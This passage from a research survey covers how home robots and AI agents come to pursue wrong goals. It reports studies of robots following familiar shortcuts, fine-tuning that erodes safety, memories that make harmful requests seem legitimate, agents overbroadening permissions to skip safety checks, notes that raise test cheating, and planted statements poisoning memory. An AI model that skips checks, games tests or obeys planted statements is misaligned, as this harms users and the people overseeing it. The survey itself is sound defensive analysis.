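- **Missing information.** In a separate version of the feeding task, success was 97.3% when the reward network could observe the food and 4.0% when it couldn't. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward managed 99.0% without observing the food.
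- **Complicated goals.** Scratching requires contact, limited force and movement between one contact and the next. More data, a larger network and perfect preferences all failed to teach this. Performance rose sharply once the researchers gave the network a ready-made signal for "has scratched".

The researchers tried to correct the behaviour by penalising the robot for straying from the situations in its training data. This made the behaviour worse, because the penalty gave the robot something else to exploit.

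A maker that asks owners to rate clips of their robot faces the same difficulty. The clips will mostly show ordinary situations, and a reward function can predict nearly every rating while giving a high score to behaviour that no clip has shown. Accurate predictions of further ratings are therefore weak evidence that the reward function is safe to train on. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with real owners, because a program supplied all the preferences.

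### How little an instruction may add

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) mostly learn by copying demonstrations, without an explicit reward. Even if every demonstration is correct, the demonstrations may do little to train the network to use the instructions that come with them.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a bound. Let $v$ be what the cameras show, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. As before, $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Training by imitation pushes down the network's average surprise at what the demonstrator did. A perfect network that sees only the images can bring this down to $H(a \mid v)$. One that also reads the instruction can reach $H(a \mid v, \ell)$. The difference is the mutual information between action and instruction, given the scene, and it is everything the network can gain from the instruction:

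$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v,\ell).$$

Mutual information is symmetric. What the instruction reveals about the action equals what the action reveals about the instruction, so

$$H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a) = I(a;\ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The inequality holds because $H(\ell \mid v, a)$, the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene and action are known, can't be negative. The information an instruction adds about the action is therefore at most the uncertainty about the instruction when only the scene is known.

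Suppose that recordings of one kitchen after dinner come with the request "put the mugs on the low shelf" 95% of the time and "put the knife in the block" the other 5%. Then

$$H(\ell \mid v) = 0.95\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.95} + 0.05\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.05} \approx 0.29 \text{ bits.}$$

The instruction would provide 1 bit of information if there were two equally common requests, and 3.3 bits if there were ten. A network that ignored the instruction would be right on 95% of those evenings and wrong every time the owner mentioned the knife. Once the arm is halfway to the shelf, the images show which request it is carrying out, so the instruction adds even less to the later movements.

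In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point to a related imbalance, which is that robot data are much richer in images than in instructions. A recording with 500 frames contains 500 images and 500 actions but only one sentence of instruction.

Training on a single household's recordings would probably make this problem worse, though none of these studies tested that. A family asks for much the same things in the same room at the same time of day, so the robot could learn to choose a task from the scene and ignore the request. Pooling data from thousands of homes may not fix this, because kitchens usually look different enough on camera for the robot to tell them apart. The robot needs examples of different requests in scenes that look like the household's own.

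The bound limits how much a network can gain from using the instruction when it trains on this data. The network may still learn to use it, because 0.29 bits is above zero and most VLAs start from models that already understand language.

Lian and colleagues tested how well a robot performs without instructions. They trained one version of a VLA on images alone and another on images and instructions, then ran both on 24 simulated tabletop tasks. The image-only version succeeded 44.6% of the time and the full version 47.8%. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, the image-only version scored between 86% and 99.6% on the three groups in which each scene is paired with only one task. In the fourth group, where the same arrangement of objects is used for ten different tasks, it scored 9.8%, about the same as guessing, compared with 97.4% for the full version.

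A high score on the first three groups is no evidence that a robot follows instructions, because a robot that never received any would score nearly as well. Testers have to change the instruction or the scene to find out whether a robot uses its instructions properly.

### Familiar movements in changed scenes

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated coffee-making test in which a robot must pick one of two objects. Its training had included every object and position, so an unfamiliar movement couldn't explain a failure. GR00T-N1.6, Nvidia's vision-language-action model, chose correctly every time when the instruction said "top" or "bottom". When the instruction said "red" or "blue" and the objects were in a new arrangement, it chose correctly 5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

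GR00T got both colours wrong, so the word was clearly affecting its choice. A robot that ignored the instruction and always took the same object would have got one colour right. The researchers explain that red objects had been low down in training, so the word "red" came to trigger a downward movement wherever the red object was. Another model, Being-H0.5, came closer to ignoring the words. It tended to take the upper object, so it scored 100% on "top" and 30% on "bottom".

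The researchers found a similar pattern with sequences. They trained three models to pack a burger and then fries, and to pack a burger and then a drink. When asked to pack fries and then a drink, the models succeeded in 0 to 15% of attempts and tended to start with the burger, which had come first in both trained sequences.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how robots fail by giving π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, 381 simulated tests with an altered instruction or scene. It carried out the original task in 52% of the tests and a different task from its training in another 15%. Counting a few runs that mixed trained tasks, it repeated familiar behaviour in 69%. It followed the changed request, or nearly did, in 27%, and its movements were incoherent in only 4%. For example, when asked to put a plate on the cabinet, it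 neatly picked up the bowl from the original task and put that there instead.

Many of these failures happened in the group of LIBERO tasks that share one scene. The information bound can't explain them, because the shared scene leaves 3.3 bits of uncertainty, so the network has to use the instruction. Chen and colleagues argue that the network uses the instruction only to select a stored behaviour. Each instruction had come with one arrangement of objects, so the network never needed to work out from the current scene what the instruction required. The same argument applies with scene and instruction swapped, since the scene can add little if the instruction already settles what to do.

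Researchers tested whether a robot's internal record of its task was steering its arm. During one task, they replaced part of the robot's internal state with the state from another task. In 109 of 200 runs, the arm ended up nearer the other task's object, which never happened without the replacement. The robot didn't complete the other task in any of them, so the altered state redirected the arm without supplying the rest of the skill.

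Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated two kinds of mistake by testing six VLAs in simulation. First they swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction the same. Five of the models almost always went to where the requested object used to be. Then they kept the original scene and asked for a different object in it. Three models went where that scene's usual task would have taken them, which the researchers call a scene shortcut. The other three, π0.5 and two relatives, mostly went to where the newly named object had stood in training, which they call an instruction shortcut. In a kitchen where the usual task in training was fetching mugs, a robot with a scene shortcut would fetch the mugs whatever its owner asked for. A robot with an instruction shortcut would go to the milk's old place when she asked for milk, even if the milk was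 in plain view elsewhere.

π0.5 turned out to be a strange case. Inside the network, attention from the object's name followed the object to its new position, so the network had located it. The arm still usually went to the old place.

The instruction can influence π0.5's movements by two routes. In the first, the parts of the network that process the image take in the object's name, and the parts that produce movement then use the processed image. In the second, the parts that produce movement use the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn. The unmodified robot reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. It reached none with the image route blocked and 64 with the direct route blocked. The image route was therefore already guiding the arm to the object, but the direct route was pulling it back to the familiar place. In the original scenes, the robot still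 reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict.

Most of this evidence comes from simulation, but the fault also appears on real robots. "Unmasking the Illusion" reports that a real arm running π0.5, fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations with fruit, sometimes grasped at a location from training when the fruit was in a new position. When the experimenters removed the lemon and asked for it, the arm picked up another object.

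### Repairs

LangForce, one of the proposed repairs, trains the network to predict movements both with and without the instruction. The training favours internal signals that make the instruction easier to infer than it would be from the images alone.

Chen and colleagues change the data. Their method, Equivariant Counterfactual Training, gives the network demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for different movements because the objects are in different places. It also trains on matching pairs of these in the same step. Zhang and colleagues leave the trained network as it is. At each step, they measure how the predicted movement $v$ (here a velocity) changes when they block each route, which gives an effect $v_g$ for the route through the image and $v_d$ for the direct one. The robot then moves according to

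$$\tilde v = v + 5\,v_g - v_d,$$

which strengthens the influence of what it sees and removes the direct pull of the words.

| Repair | Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangForce | Four simulated placing tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| LangForce | Real arm, four vegetables | 59.2% | 80.8% |
| Counterfactual training | Simulation, objects swapped | 36% | 59% |
| Counterfactual training | Simulation, request changed | 21% | 28% |
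| Counterfactual training | Real arm, new positions | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Route adjustment | Simulation, objects moved | 16.6% | 40.8% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods because the tasks and starting models differ. Each comparison still shows a gain, and performance on familiar tasks fell only slightly where the researchers measured it. Route adjustment lowered the success rate on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 95.2%, and counterfactual training lowered the real arm's successes in familiar positions from 40 out of 40 to 37 out of 40.

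The real-arm result for counterfactual training is the most useful one for a maker, because it compares two robots that each learned from 400 demonstrations, one set repeating a single layout and the other covering four. Variety alone raised success in new positions from 3 to 30 out of 40, and pairing the demonstrations added five more. In simulation, success on swapped objects and changed requests stayed at least 34 points below success on familiar tasks, even with all the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them.

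The new training data has to vary the things the robot should pay attention to, though. In one group of simulated tasks, every training instruction was about a bowl, and the new data varied only where the bowl had to go. When asked to put the bowl somewhere new, the robot wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 runs, down from 29, but it still picked up the bowl when asked for a different object. A maker that varies where the mugs go can't assume that the robot will also learn to tell a mug from a knife. The robot must also be able to see what has changed. An early version of the method mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed which movement was correct but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on familiar tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

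Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested LangForce and π0.5 on simulated tasks with moved objects or changed requests. In one group of tasks with changed requests, LangForce succeeded 48% of the time and π0.5 1%. In another group, with moved objects, LangForce succeeded 4% of the time and π0.5 38%. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but the results fit the idea that a robot trained to rely on words may make less use of what it sees. The paper's own method first uses images alone to train the part of the network that produces movement, then adds instructions. Its best version still failed on most attempts, averaging 27% success over all the altered tasks, compared with 14% for LangForce and 11% for π0.5.

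Lian and colleagues think the lasting solution is to collect data in which the same scene comes with many different requests. For a home robot, this would mean deliberately recording unusual requests in the same kitchen as the common ones. In the earlier example, asking for the knife as often as the mugs would raise the limit from 0.29 to 1 bit.

### A wrong goal or poor generalisation

When a robot reaches for where the milk used to be, one could say that it is pursuing the wrong goal, or just that its training doesn't carry over to new situations. It isn't obvious that the robot has a goal at all.

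One reason to say the robots learned a wrong goal is that their failures are orderly. Only 4% of Chen and colleagues' runs collapsed, and most of the rest were competent performances of some trained task. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* doesn't require a system to represent a goal internally, and it counts a system as capable of the intended goal if a little tuning would make it succeed. π0.5 seems to meet this standard for some objects. In 50 attempts it never reached a carton of milk that had been moved, but with route adjustment and no further training it reached the milk in 46. Calling this a wrong goal is also useful because it helps people predict where the robot will go next time.

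One objection is that a goal should explain what a robot does across many situations, and some of these behaviours look more like responses to a cue. "Move down on hearing 'red'" is hardly a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* formalises this distinction by testing whether a run is more probable under an agent maximising some reward or a "device" following a fixed rule. Only the first counts as pursuing a goal. A VLA that replays stored movements may well be closer to a device. However, in nine of Chen and colleagues' tests, they swapped two objects and then shifted them, and each time the arm followed the wrong object to its new position, so it was not purely replaying movements.

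Sometimes the model has lost the ability to locate the named object. In π0, an older related model, blocking either route never made the robot reach for a moved object, and attention from the object's name didn't follow the object either. In π0.5, route adjustment helped with soup and butter but not with barbecue sauce, whose name the network barely connected with the right part of the image. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* attributes such losses to compromises that make the model fast enough to control a robot. When the researchers gave a small model one low-resolution image instead of several detailed ones, its score on a pointing test fell from 29.5 to 7.5.

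"Wrong goal" fits the CoinRun agents, the feeding robot and π0.5 with the milk, while "poor generalisation" better fits π0 and π0.5 with the barbecue sauce. The arm's mistake looks the same either way, but the distinction matters for repair. A robot that has already found the milk may need only an adjustment, while one that can't find it needs more training.

These results also complicate the check for clumsiness suggested earlier, which was to ask the robot to put a knife in the block. If it does so when asked but puts the knife on the shelf every evening, clumsiness is still an unlikely explanation. But if it uses the shelf even when asked to use the block, we can no longer conclude that it can't use the block. The familiar kitchen may be triggering its usual trip to the shelf, and the robot might be able to use the block in a room it has never seen.

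## Experiments on changes made after deployment

The robots in the previous section learned a wrong goal in training. A robot that starts with the right goal can still lose it after sale, when someone retrains it or edits the code that scores its options, or when it writes a note about its owner. Most of the experiments on these changes used chatbots and software agents without bodies, so applying their results to home robots requires some care.

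### Learning from its own attempts

RECAP, a training method from the company Physical Intelligence, improves a VLA using recordings of its own attempts and of people correcting it. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) introduces both the method and a robot model trained with it. It works in four steps:

1. The maker collects demonstrations, recordings of the robot's attempts, including poor ones, and recordings of people taking over when it made mistakes.
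2. A second network, the value function, learns from these recordings to predict how well an attempt will turn out from any point in it.
3. The method uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than what the robot would typically do in that situation. It reduces the advantage to a yes-or-no marker, $I_t$.
4. The VLA trains on all the recordings, with the marker as an extra input. When the robot later works with the marker set to "yes", it favours actions of the better kind.

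The maker can then record new attempts and repeat the process. *ExToken* (2026), a paper on a related method, explains that the same network learns to act both with and without the marker. In the notation used earlier, training minimises the average of

$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)\;-\;\alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t, \ell),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is ordinary imitation. The second allows the robot to learn from a poor attempt without repeating it, because the network learns that such actions go with the marker "no".

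This formula doesn't define a good outcome. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a real robot doesn't receive rewards automatically. A person, a hand-written check or a learned success detector has to judge each attempt, and those judgements set the goal.

Suppose a kitchen robot holding a paring knife takes it to a low shelf a third of the time and to the knife block otherwise. The shelf is easier to reach, so 90% of shelf attempts end with a clear worktop, compared with 60% of block attempts. If the judge checks only whether the worktop is clear, the average success rate is 0.7. The shelf then has an advantage of +0.2 and the block −0.1, so the robot learns to prefer the shelf. If the judge also counts a knife within a child's reach as a failure, the average drops to 0.4. The shelf's advantage becomes −0.4 and the block's +0.2,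 so the robot learns to prefer the block from the same recordings.

Luo and colleagues warn that an automatic check can miss an error it doesn't sense, which training can then reinforce and the robot can carry out. They add that restoring old software doesn't repair a damaged object. In work they review, adding recordings of robots' own practice to the training data often brought modest gains that levelled off and sometimes reversed.

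A robot that learns from corrections can be changed by people other than its owner. If a dinner guest grabs the arm and moves the mugs to another cupboard, the recording looks much like one of the owner doing so. A maker that trains on corrections from homes would need to record who made each one and check the corrected behaviour against its safety limits before using it.

### Fine-tuning on bad data and on harmless data

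Retraining can also damage behaviour unrelated to the new training data. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a small Google model that reads images and text, on 1,500 examples that each paired a photograph of a face with a question and a racist answer. They tested the model on unrelated subjects, with 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 text-only questions. Another language model scored the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question.

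The average score on the image questions rose from 1.4 before fine-tuning to 70.7 afterwards, while the fine-tuned model scored 41.2 on the text-only questions. The gap was wider with the smallest adapter tested, where the model scored 39.1 on images and only 1.2 on text. A maker that tested this model only with written questions would have found almost nothing wrong.

The paper also reports a large rise when only 10% of the training examples were harmful. The size of the rise is uncertain because the paper gives the same result, 39.12 ± 1.51, for this mixture and for the smallest adapter trained entirely on harmful examples. Two separate experiments are unlikely to match to two decimal places in both the score and its margin. One value may be a copying error, or both may describe the same run, but the paper doesn't explain the match. It calls the rise at 10% sharp, so the direction is probably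 right even if the figure is wrong.

Gulati and Raval tried two remedies. First, they fine-tuned the damaged model again on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject, which lowered the image score to 40.8 and undid about 43% of the rise. They also tried steering, which subtracts from the model's internal activity the average difference between the damaged model and the original. At best, this lowered the score to 50.4 and undid about 29% of the rise. The effect of steering also depended on the layer where they applied it, and the strength that gave the best result at one layer left the score at 69.1 at another.

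The model in this experiment did not control a robot. The study also covers mainly one small model and one round of fine-tuning, and its data was much more harmful than a maker would knowingly collect in kitchens. Most makers have more reason to ask whether seemingly harmless data can also do damage.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a language model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned text-only language models on 3,000 examples from a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then tested them with a standard set of harmful requests. Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to 12.7%, and LLaMA-3.1-8B's rose from 3.2% to 9.8%.

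Bach and colleagues found that the damage depended on which examples they used. For each example $i$, they measured the size of the gradient, $G_i = \lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i; \theta_0) \rVert$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error on the example. A larger gradient means the example would change the model's weights more strongly. Training on the fifth of examples with the largest gradients raised harmful compliance to 18.4% and 15.1%, while training on the fifth nearest the middle raised it only to 5.8% and 4.9%. The examples with the largest gradients tended to differ in format from the model's usual answers, such as a one-word reply where it would have written a paragraph. Bach and colleagues think these examples push a model back towards its state before safety training. Their measurements fit that explanation, but some of the evidence is weak.

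Leaving out the examples that would change the weights most seems to be a precaution with little downside, as it reduced performance only slightly in these tests. But it could make personalisation harder, because an owner mostly teaches her robot things that it currently does differently, and those lessons may well be the ones that would change the weights most.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a VLA keeps its safety limits after fine-tuning on ordinary household recordings. The closest evidence is the simulation result described earlier, in which a VLA fine-tuned on safe demonstrations broke safety constraints less often, but still did so in over half of its episodes. A model that breaks constraints this often has little safe behaviour to lose, so for some robots the first problem is training the model to observe the limits.

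Someone could also corrupt a robot on purpose. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions poisoned training data as a possible cause of unsafe movements.

### Memories that make a request seem reasonable

A stored note can change what a machine does without any retraining. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots harmless memories of ten fictional users, on topics such as hobbies, work and plans. They sent the same harmful requests to chatbots with and without these memories. The chatbots with memories consulted three of them for each reply. The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer.

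| Language model | Without memory | With memory (range over five memory systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5 to 29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8 to 29.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9 to 24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0 to 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4 to 30.9 |

Memory increased harmful compliance in all 25 combinations. Compared with the chatbot without memory, the relative increase ranged from 15.8% to 243.7% and the absolute increase from 4 to 22 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest relative increase, but this doesn't show that it is safer, because it already gave harmful answers to 23% of requests without memory.

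Guo and colleagues use the term intent legitimation for this failure, in which the chatbot infers an innocent reason for a harmful request from its memories of the user. In their example, a chatbot that knew its user went hiking treated a harmful request as a question about campfires. When the researchers added conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble, compliance rose mainly for harmful requests on related subjects. In a harder version of the test, with requests worded to suit each user, compliance rose most for a woman who had lost relatives and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, a description that will also fit some owners of companion robots.

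A kitchen robot might store a note that the owner's grandson loves helping her cook. If someone then asks the robot to hand him the paring knife, the note makes the request sound like part of a supervised cooking lesson, even if the boy is alone in the room. The note is true, and deleting it would make the robot worse at its job.

Guo and colleagues tested a simple remedy: the agent looks for memories that might excuse the request and reminds itself not to use them that way. With GPT-4o-mini and two of the memory systems, harmful compliance fell from about 29% to about 19%, and the agent answered questions about its users roughly as well as before. With a third system, compliance fell only to 24%, and one measure of answer quality dropped by more than a third. They take the falls in compliance as evidence that intent legitimation is a major cause of the problem. However, the two better results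 are below the 23% that the same model scored with no memory at all, so the reminder probably also makes the model more cautious in general.

### Permissions that outgrow their occasion

An owner who is tired of being asked about every mug may tell the robot to stop checking, when she means only the mugs. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested what software agents do with permissions like this one.

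Each agent first did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user said it didn't need to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the agent received the note along with a much more serious simulated task that called for a check with the user or an optional safety check. A language model rated the stakes of the typical chore 2 out of 10 and those of the typical later task 9.

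Without the notes, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding chores, but they did just as much harm in everyday tasks. They also led the agents to skip safety checks that wouldn't have disturbed the user.

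Liang and colleagues separate two causes. The agent may write a note that covers situations in which the user's original words didn't apply, or it may write an accurate note and later apply it to situations the note doesn't cover.

In the kitchen, an accurate note would be "when putting mugs away, don't ask first", and an overbroad one would be "don't ask before moving things". Suppose the robot should ask about 1 in 20 of the objects it handles, such as a box of tablets. A robot that follows the accurate note exactly never wrongly moves an object without asking. With the overbroad note, it is still right about the mugs but wrongly moves 5% of the objects without asking.

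A language model compared 599 of the agents' notes with what the user had said and rated 93% of them as broader. In a variant of the experiment, the user said only that the agent should prioritise speed "here", and only 32 of the 575 resulting notes limited this to the current task. Most of the others recorded speed as a lasting goal, which is a direct example of a changed goal.

Giving agents the original transcript of the user's words instead of a note made them skip the check less often, though the two models still skipped it in 10% to 60% of episodes. The improvement was large when the task involved a single item. It mostly disappeared when the agent had to carry out a batch of decisions, one of which was harmful, and clearing a table after dinner looks more like the batch. The earlier suggestion that makers store the supporting evidence next to each preference is therefore only a partial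 remedy.

A maker can't rely on reading the notes in the robot's memory either, because how broad a note looked didn't consistently predict how often it led to an unsafe action. Someone has to test how the robot acts when it has the note.

Agents can likewise apply notes about procedures where they don't fit. In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests and kept notes on how they did it. They then attempted programming tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The notes raised the cheating rate of Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74%, but that of Fable 5, a stronger model, only from 18% to 19%. A home robot that revises its own success checks might similarly learn to change any check it fails. The study tested mostly one family of models, in scenarios designed to expose the problem, and the agents did not control robots.

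Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, looked at how such notes build up over an ordinary conversation. They had simulated users chat for 24 turns with OpenClaw, a personal assistant program that keeps its instructions and memories in text files, and then inspected how the files had changed. They scored each changed file from 0 to 3 on whether it loosened the need for confirmation ($A$), widened the use of tools ($T$) or encouraged unchecked action ($U$). The file's weight $W$ runs from 1 for short-term notes to 3 for core instructions and long-term memory:

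$$\text{harm score} = W \times \frac{A + T + U}{3}.$$

An addition to long-term memory that scores 2 for confirmation, 0 for tools and 1 for unchecked action gives the file a harm score of 3. Across four language models, the total harm score for a routine conversation averaged between 3.9 and 6.7, roughly equivalent to changing one or two files to that degree. Adding an explicit malicious instruction to the same conversations raised a model's average by at most 1.1, and some kinds of instruction lowered it, so most of the loosening came from the ordinary chat. Conversations built from real users' messages scored lower but still above zero.

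These scores measure changes to notes, and Xu and colleagues don't show how often the notes would lead to a harmful act. "The Memory Trap" suggests that such notes can matter a lot. Xu and colleagues also built StateGuard, an early form of update gate that reviews each change to the files and undoes risky ones. It brought the harm score close to zero but undid 48% to 61% of the harmless changes. An owner whose robot forgot half of what she taught it would probably switch the guard off, so Xu and colleagues' suggestion to ask the user about doubtful changes seems more practical.

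### A change of mind or a planted note

The memories in these studies came from the user. A home robot also hears visitors, the television and people reading aloud, and it has to decide which statements reflect what its owner wants. Accepting every new statement would let anyone change its record of the owner's preferences, but rejecting everything that contradicts that record would prevent the owner from changing them, for example when a baby arrives.

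Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove that simple rules can't escape this trade-off. They consider rules that look only at where a statement came from and how long ago the agent last had support for the belief it contradicts. Let $\delta$ measure how different planted statements are from genuine ones on those two features when the attacker imitates the user as closely as possible. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. Then, against the best such attacker,

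$$P(\text{accept a planted statement}) + P(\text{reject a genuine one}) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

For example, if $\delta$ is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so a rule that rejects 10% of an owner's genuine changes must accept at least 70% of such an attacker's statements.

The bound applies only to rules that ignore everything else. The system, also called CAPTURE, uses the whole history of the conversation. When a new statement arrives, it can keep the old belief, add a new one, restrict the old one to certain situations, replace it, quarantine the new statement or ask the user. A quarantined statement can't influence the agent, and CAPTURE deletes it after about two weeks unless further evidence supports it. The designers limited the system to one question per twelve interactions.

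They compared it with other methods on 480 simulated conversations:

| Method | Planted statements that worked | Genuine changes followed | Sarcasm, typos and weak hints wrongly stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the most recent statement | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Trust only the user's own channel | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

The last column would matter in a kitchen, where an exasperated owner might say "fine, just leave everything on the floor, then".

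CAPTURE loses its security advantage when the attacker adapts to it. An attacker who knew the system and searched for wording to get past it succeeded 24.7% of the time. The simple rule that trusts only the user's channel let through 22.1% of adaptive attacks, a difference within the margin of error. CAPTURE still followed more of the genuine changes than the simple rule did. Twelve outside testers, who wrote their own attacks without seeing the researchers' templates, succeeded 18.3% of the time.

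The hardest attacks to resist came through the user, who had pasted in a passage written by an attacker. These succeeded against the channel rule 43.6% of the time and against CAPTURE 17.5% of the time. Similarly, a robot's owner might read a leaflet aloud or repeat what a salesman told her. For these text-based agents, the channel of each statement was always known, but a robot would also have to work out who is speaking and might mistake a child who says "I'm Mum" for the mother.

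Hossain and colleagues also replayed conversations that 40 real people had held with an assistant over two to three weeks. CAPTURE still followed preferences better than a rival, but the replay is weaker evidence about security because the researchers wrote the attacks themselves. Their design includes a safety threshold that nothing in memory can change. When they removed it, the agent followed 4 percentage points more of the genuine changes, but attacks on its safety succeeded three times as often. This is further evidence for keeping a maker's limits separate from anything the robot learns about its owner.

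### Editing the goal itself

When retraining or a stored note changes a robot's goal, the change is usually a side effect. But some robots have a separate piece of software that scores possible outcomes, and someone can edit it to change the goal directly. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, started with a robot built to protect people. It chose its actions by predicting their consequences, including those for a person nearby. In three experiments, they showed that a small change was enough to make the same robot behave competitively, or even aggressively.

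A simplified formula, which is not theirs, shows why so little had to change. Let $h$ be how well an action is predicted to turn out for the person and $r$ how well for the robot, and let the robot choose the action with the highest value of

$$a\,h + b\,r.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the robot protects the person. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, it competes with her, and with $a = -1$ and $b = 0$, it picks whatever is worst for her. All three versions use the same parts to recognise a child, predict that he will reach for the knife and move the robot's arm. These parts also make the third version dangerous, because a robot has to predict harm to aim for it.

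Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone can't prevent such misuse, because the abilities that make a robot protective can always be used for the opposite aim. They still favour building ethical robots, but call for governance backed by legislation. Arguably, though, a separate goal module is also easier to protect. A maker can lock one small file and compare it with the original, whereas nobody can tell from reading a network's weights that its behaviour around knives has changed. The experiment does show that the module needs this protection and that tests of skill won't reveal an edit to it, since the reversed robot would still pass any test of whether it can find and carry a knife.

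### Which results carry over to robots

The memory results probably carry over best to home robots, because a planner like CarryOn's uses its notes much as the agents in these experiments do. A home robot takes its notes from speech in a busy household, so it has more ways to pick up a bad one, and it can't undo an injury that results. However, fixed constraints like those in Silver and colleagues' planner would stop the robot from putting a blade on the low shelf because of an overbroad note.

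The rates in these experiments won't carry over to home robots. Liang and colleagues chose tasks in which skipping the check was harmful, whereas most of a home robot's tasks are low-risk, such as handling mugs. A figure of 79% therefore doesn't mean that a robot with such a note would do something dangerous on 79% of evenings. Some of the models that Guo and colleagues tested are also fairly old, and the result for Fable 5 shows that newer models may react quite differently to the same kind of note.

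The fine-tuning results apply fairly directly when the maker retrains a planner built on a model like Gemma. They are much weaker evidence about a VLA that outputs only movements, because the experiments mostly measured what models say, including whether they refuse harmful requests. Retraining could instead make such a VLA lose a learned behaviour, such as always putting knives in the block. Gulati and Raval found a gap between image and text questions, which suggests that testers should check for this loss with camera images and real movements, since a written questionnaire might miss it.

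Of the studies covered here, only Vanderelst and Winfield's changed a robot's goal and observed how the robot then behaved. Their result should hold for any machine that scores outcomes separately from predicting them. A VLA has no separate scoring module, but a maker that trains one with a method like RECAP uses something close to it outside the model to judge the robot's attempts. If someone reversed those judgements, the robot would learn the reversed goal in the next round of training.

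The routes can also feed into one another, though none of these experiments tested this. Suppose an overbroad note leads a robot to put the tablets away on the low shelf without asking, and the success check counts this as a success because it only tests whether the worktop is clear. The next round of training then makes the habit part of the weights. If the owner later deletes the note, the robot will still put the tablets there.

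## Records from robots and vehicles in use

It is too early to say whether such a chain of errors happens in real homes. Few robots that handle household objects are in use, and their makers publish little about how they behave. The public record for cars is better and includes cases where a maker changed how its cars drive with a software update.

### Home robots on sale

Robot vacuum cleaners have been common for years, but machines that pick things up and put them away are only starting to reach buyers. PrimeBOT, a Chinese company, says it had built 10,000 personal robots by 8 November 2026, half of them in the previous two weeks. According to Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, buyers in seven Chinese cities began receiving them on 1 October, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000). We can't tell from the production figure how many are in homes,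 because some may still be in a warehouse and the article mentions shops and schools as well as households.

Counts of humanoid robots have the same weakness. A market research firm quoted by Global Times says the Chinese company AgiBot shipped about 8,400 in the first half of 2026, or 44% of the world total, which implies about 19,000 overall. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) relays an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 were installed in the previous year but only a few thousand were working. He said most of the rest were bought for entertainment. This is one executive's guess passed on by a company blog, but I know of no better figure.

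Figure, a Californian company, has tested its robots in 30 homes where they had not trained. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed 56% of the trials. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. These are the company's own results, and they count finished tasks, so they don't show whether the robots kept to a household's preferences or to any safety limit.

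The most fully described home robot is NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid from 1X, a company founded in Norway and now based in California. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) describes the monthly plan as a six-month commitment. 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025 and promised the first deliveries for 2026.

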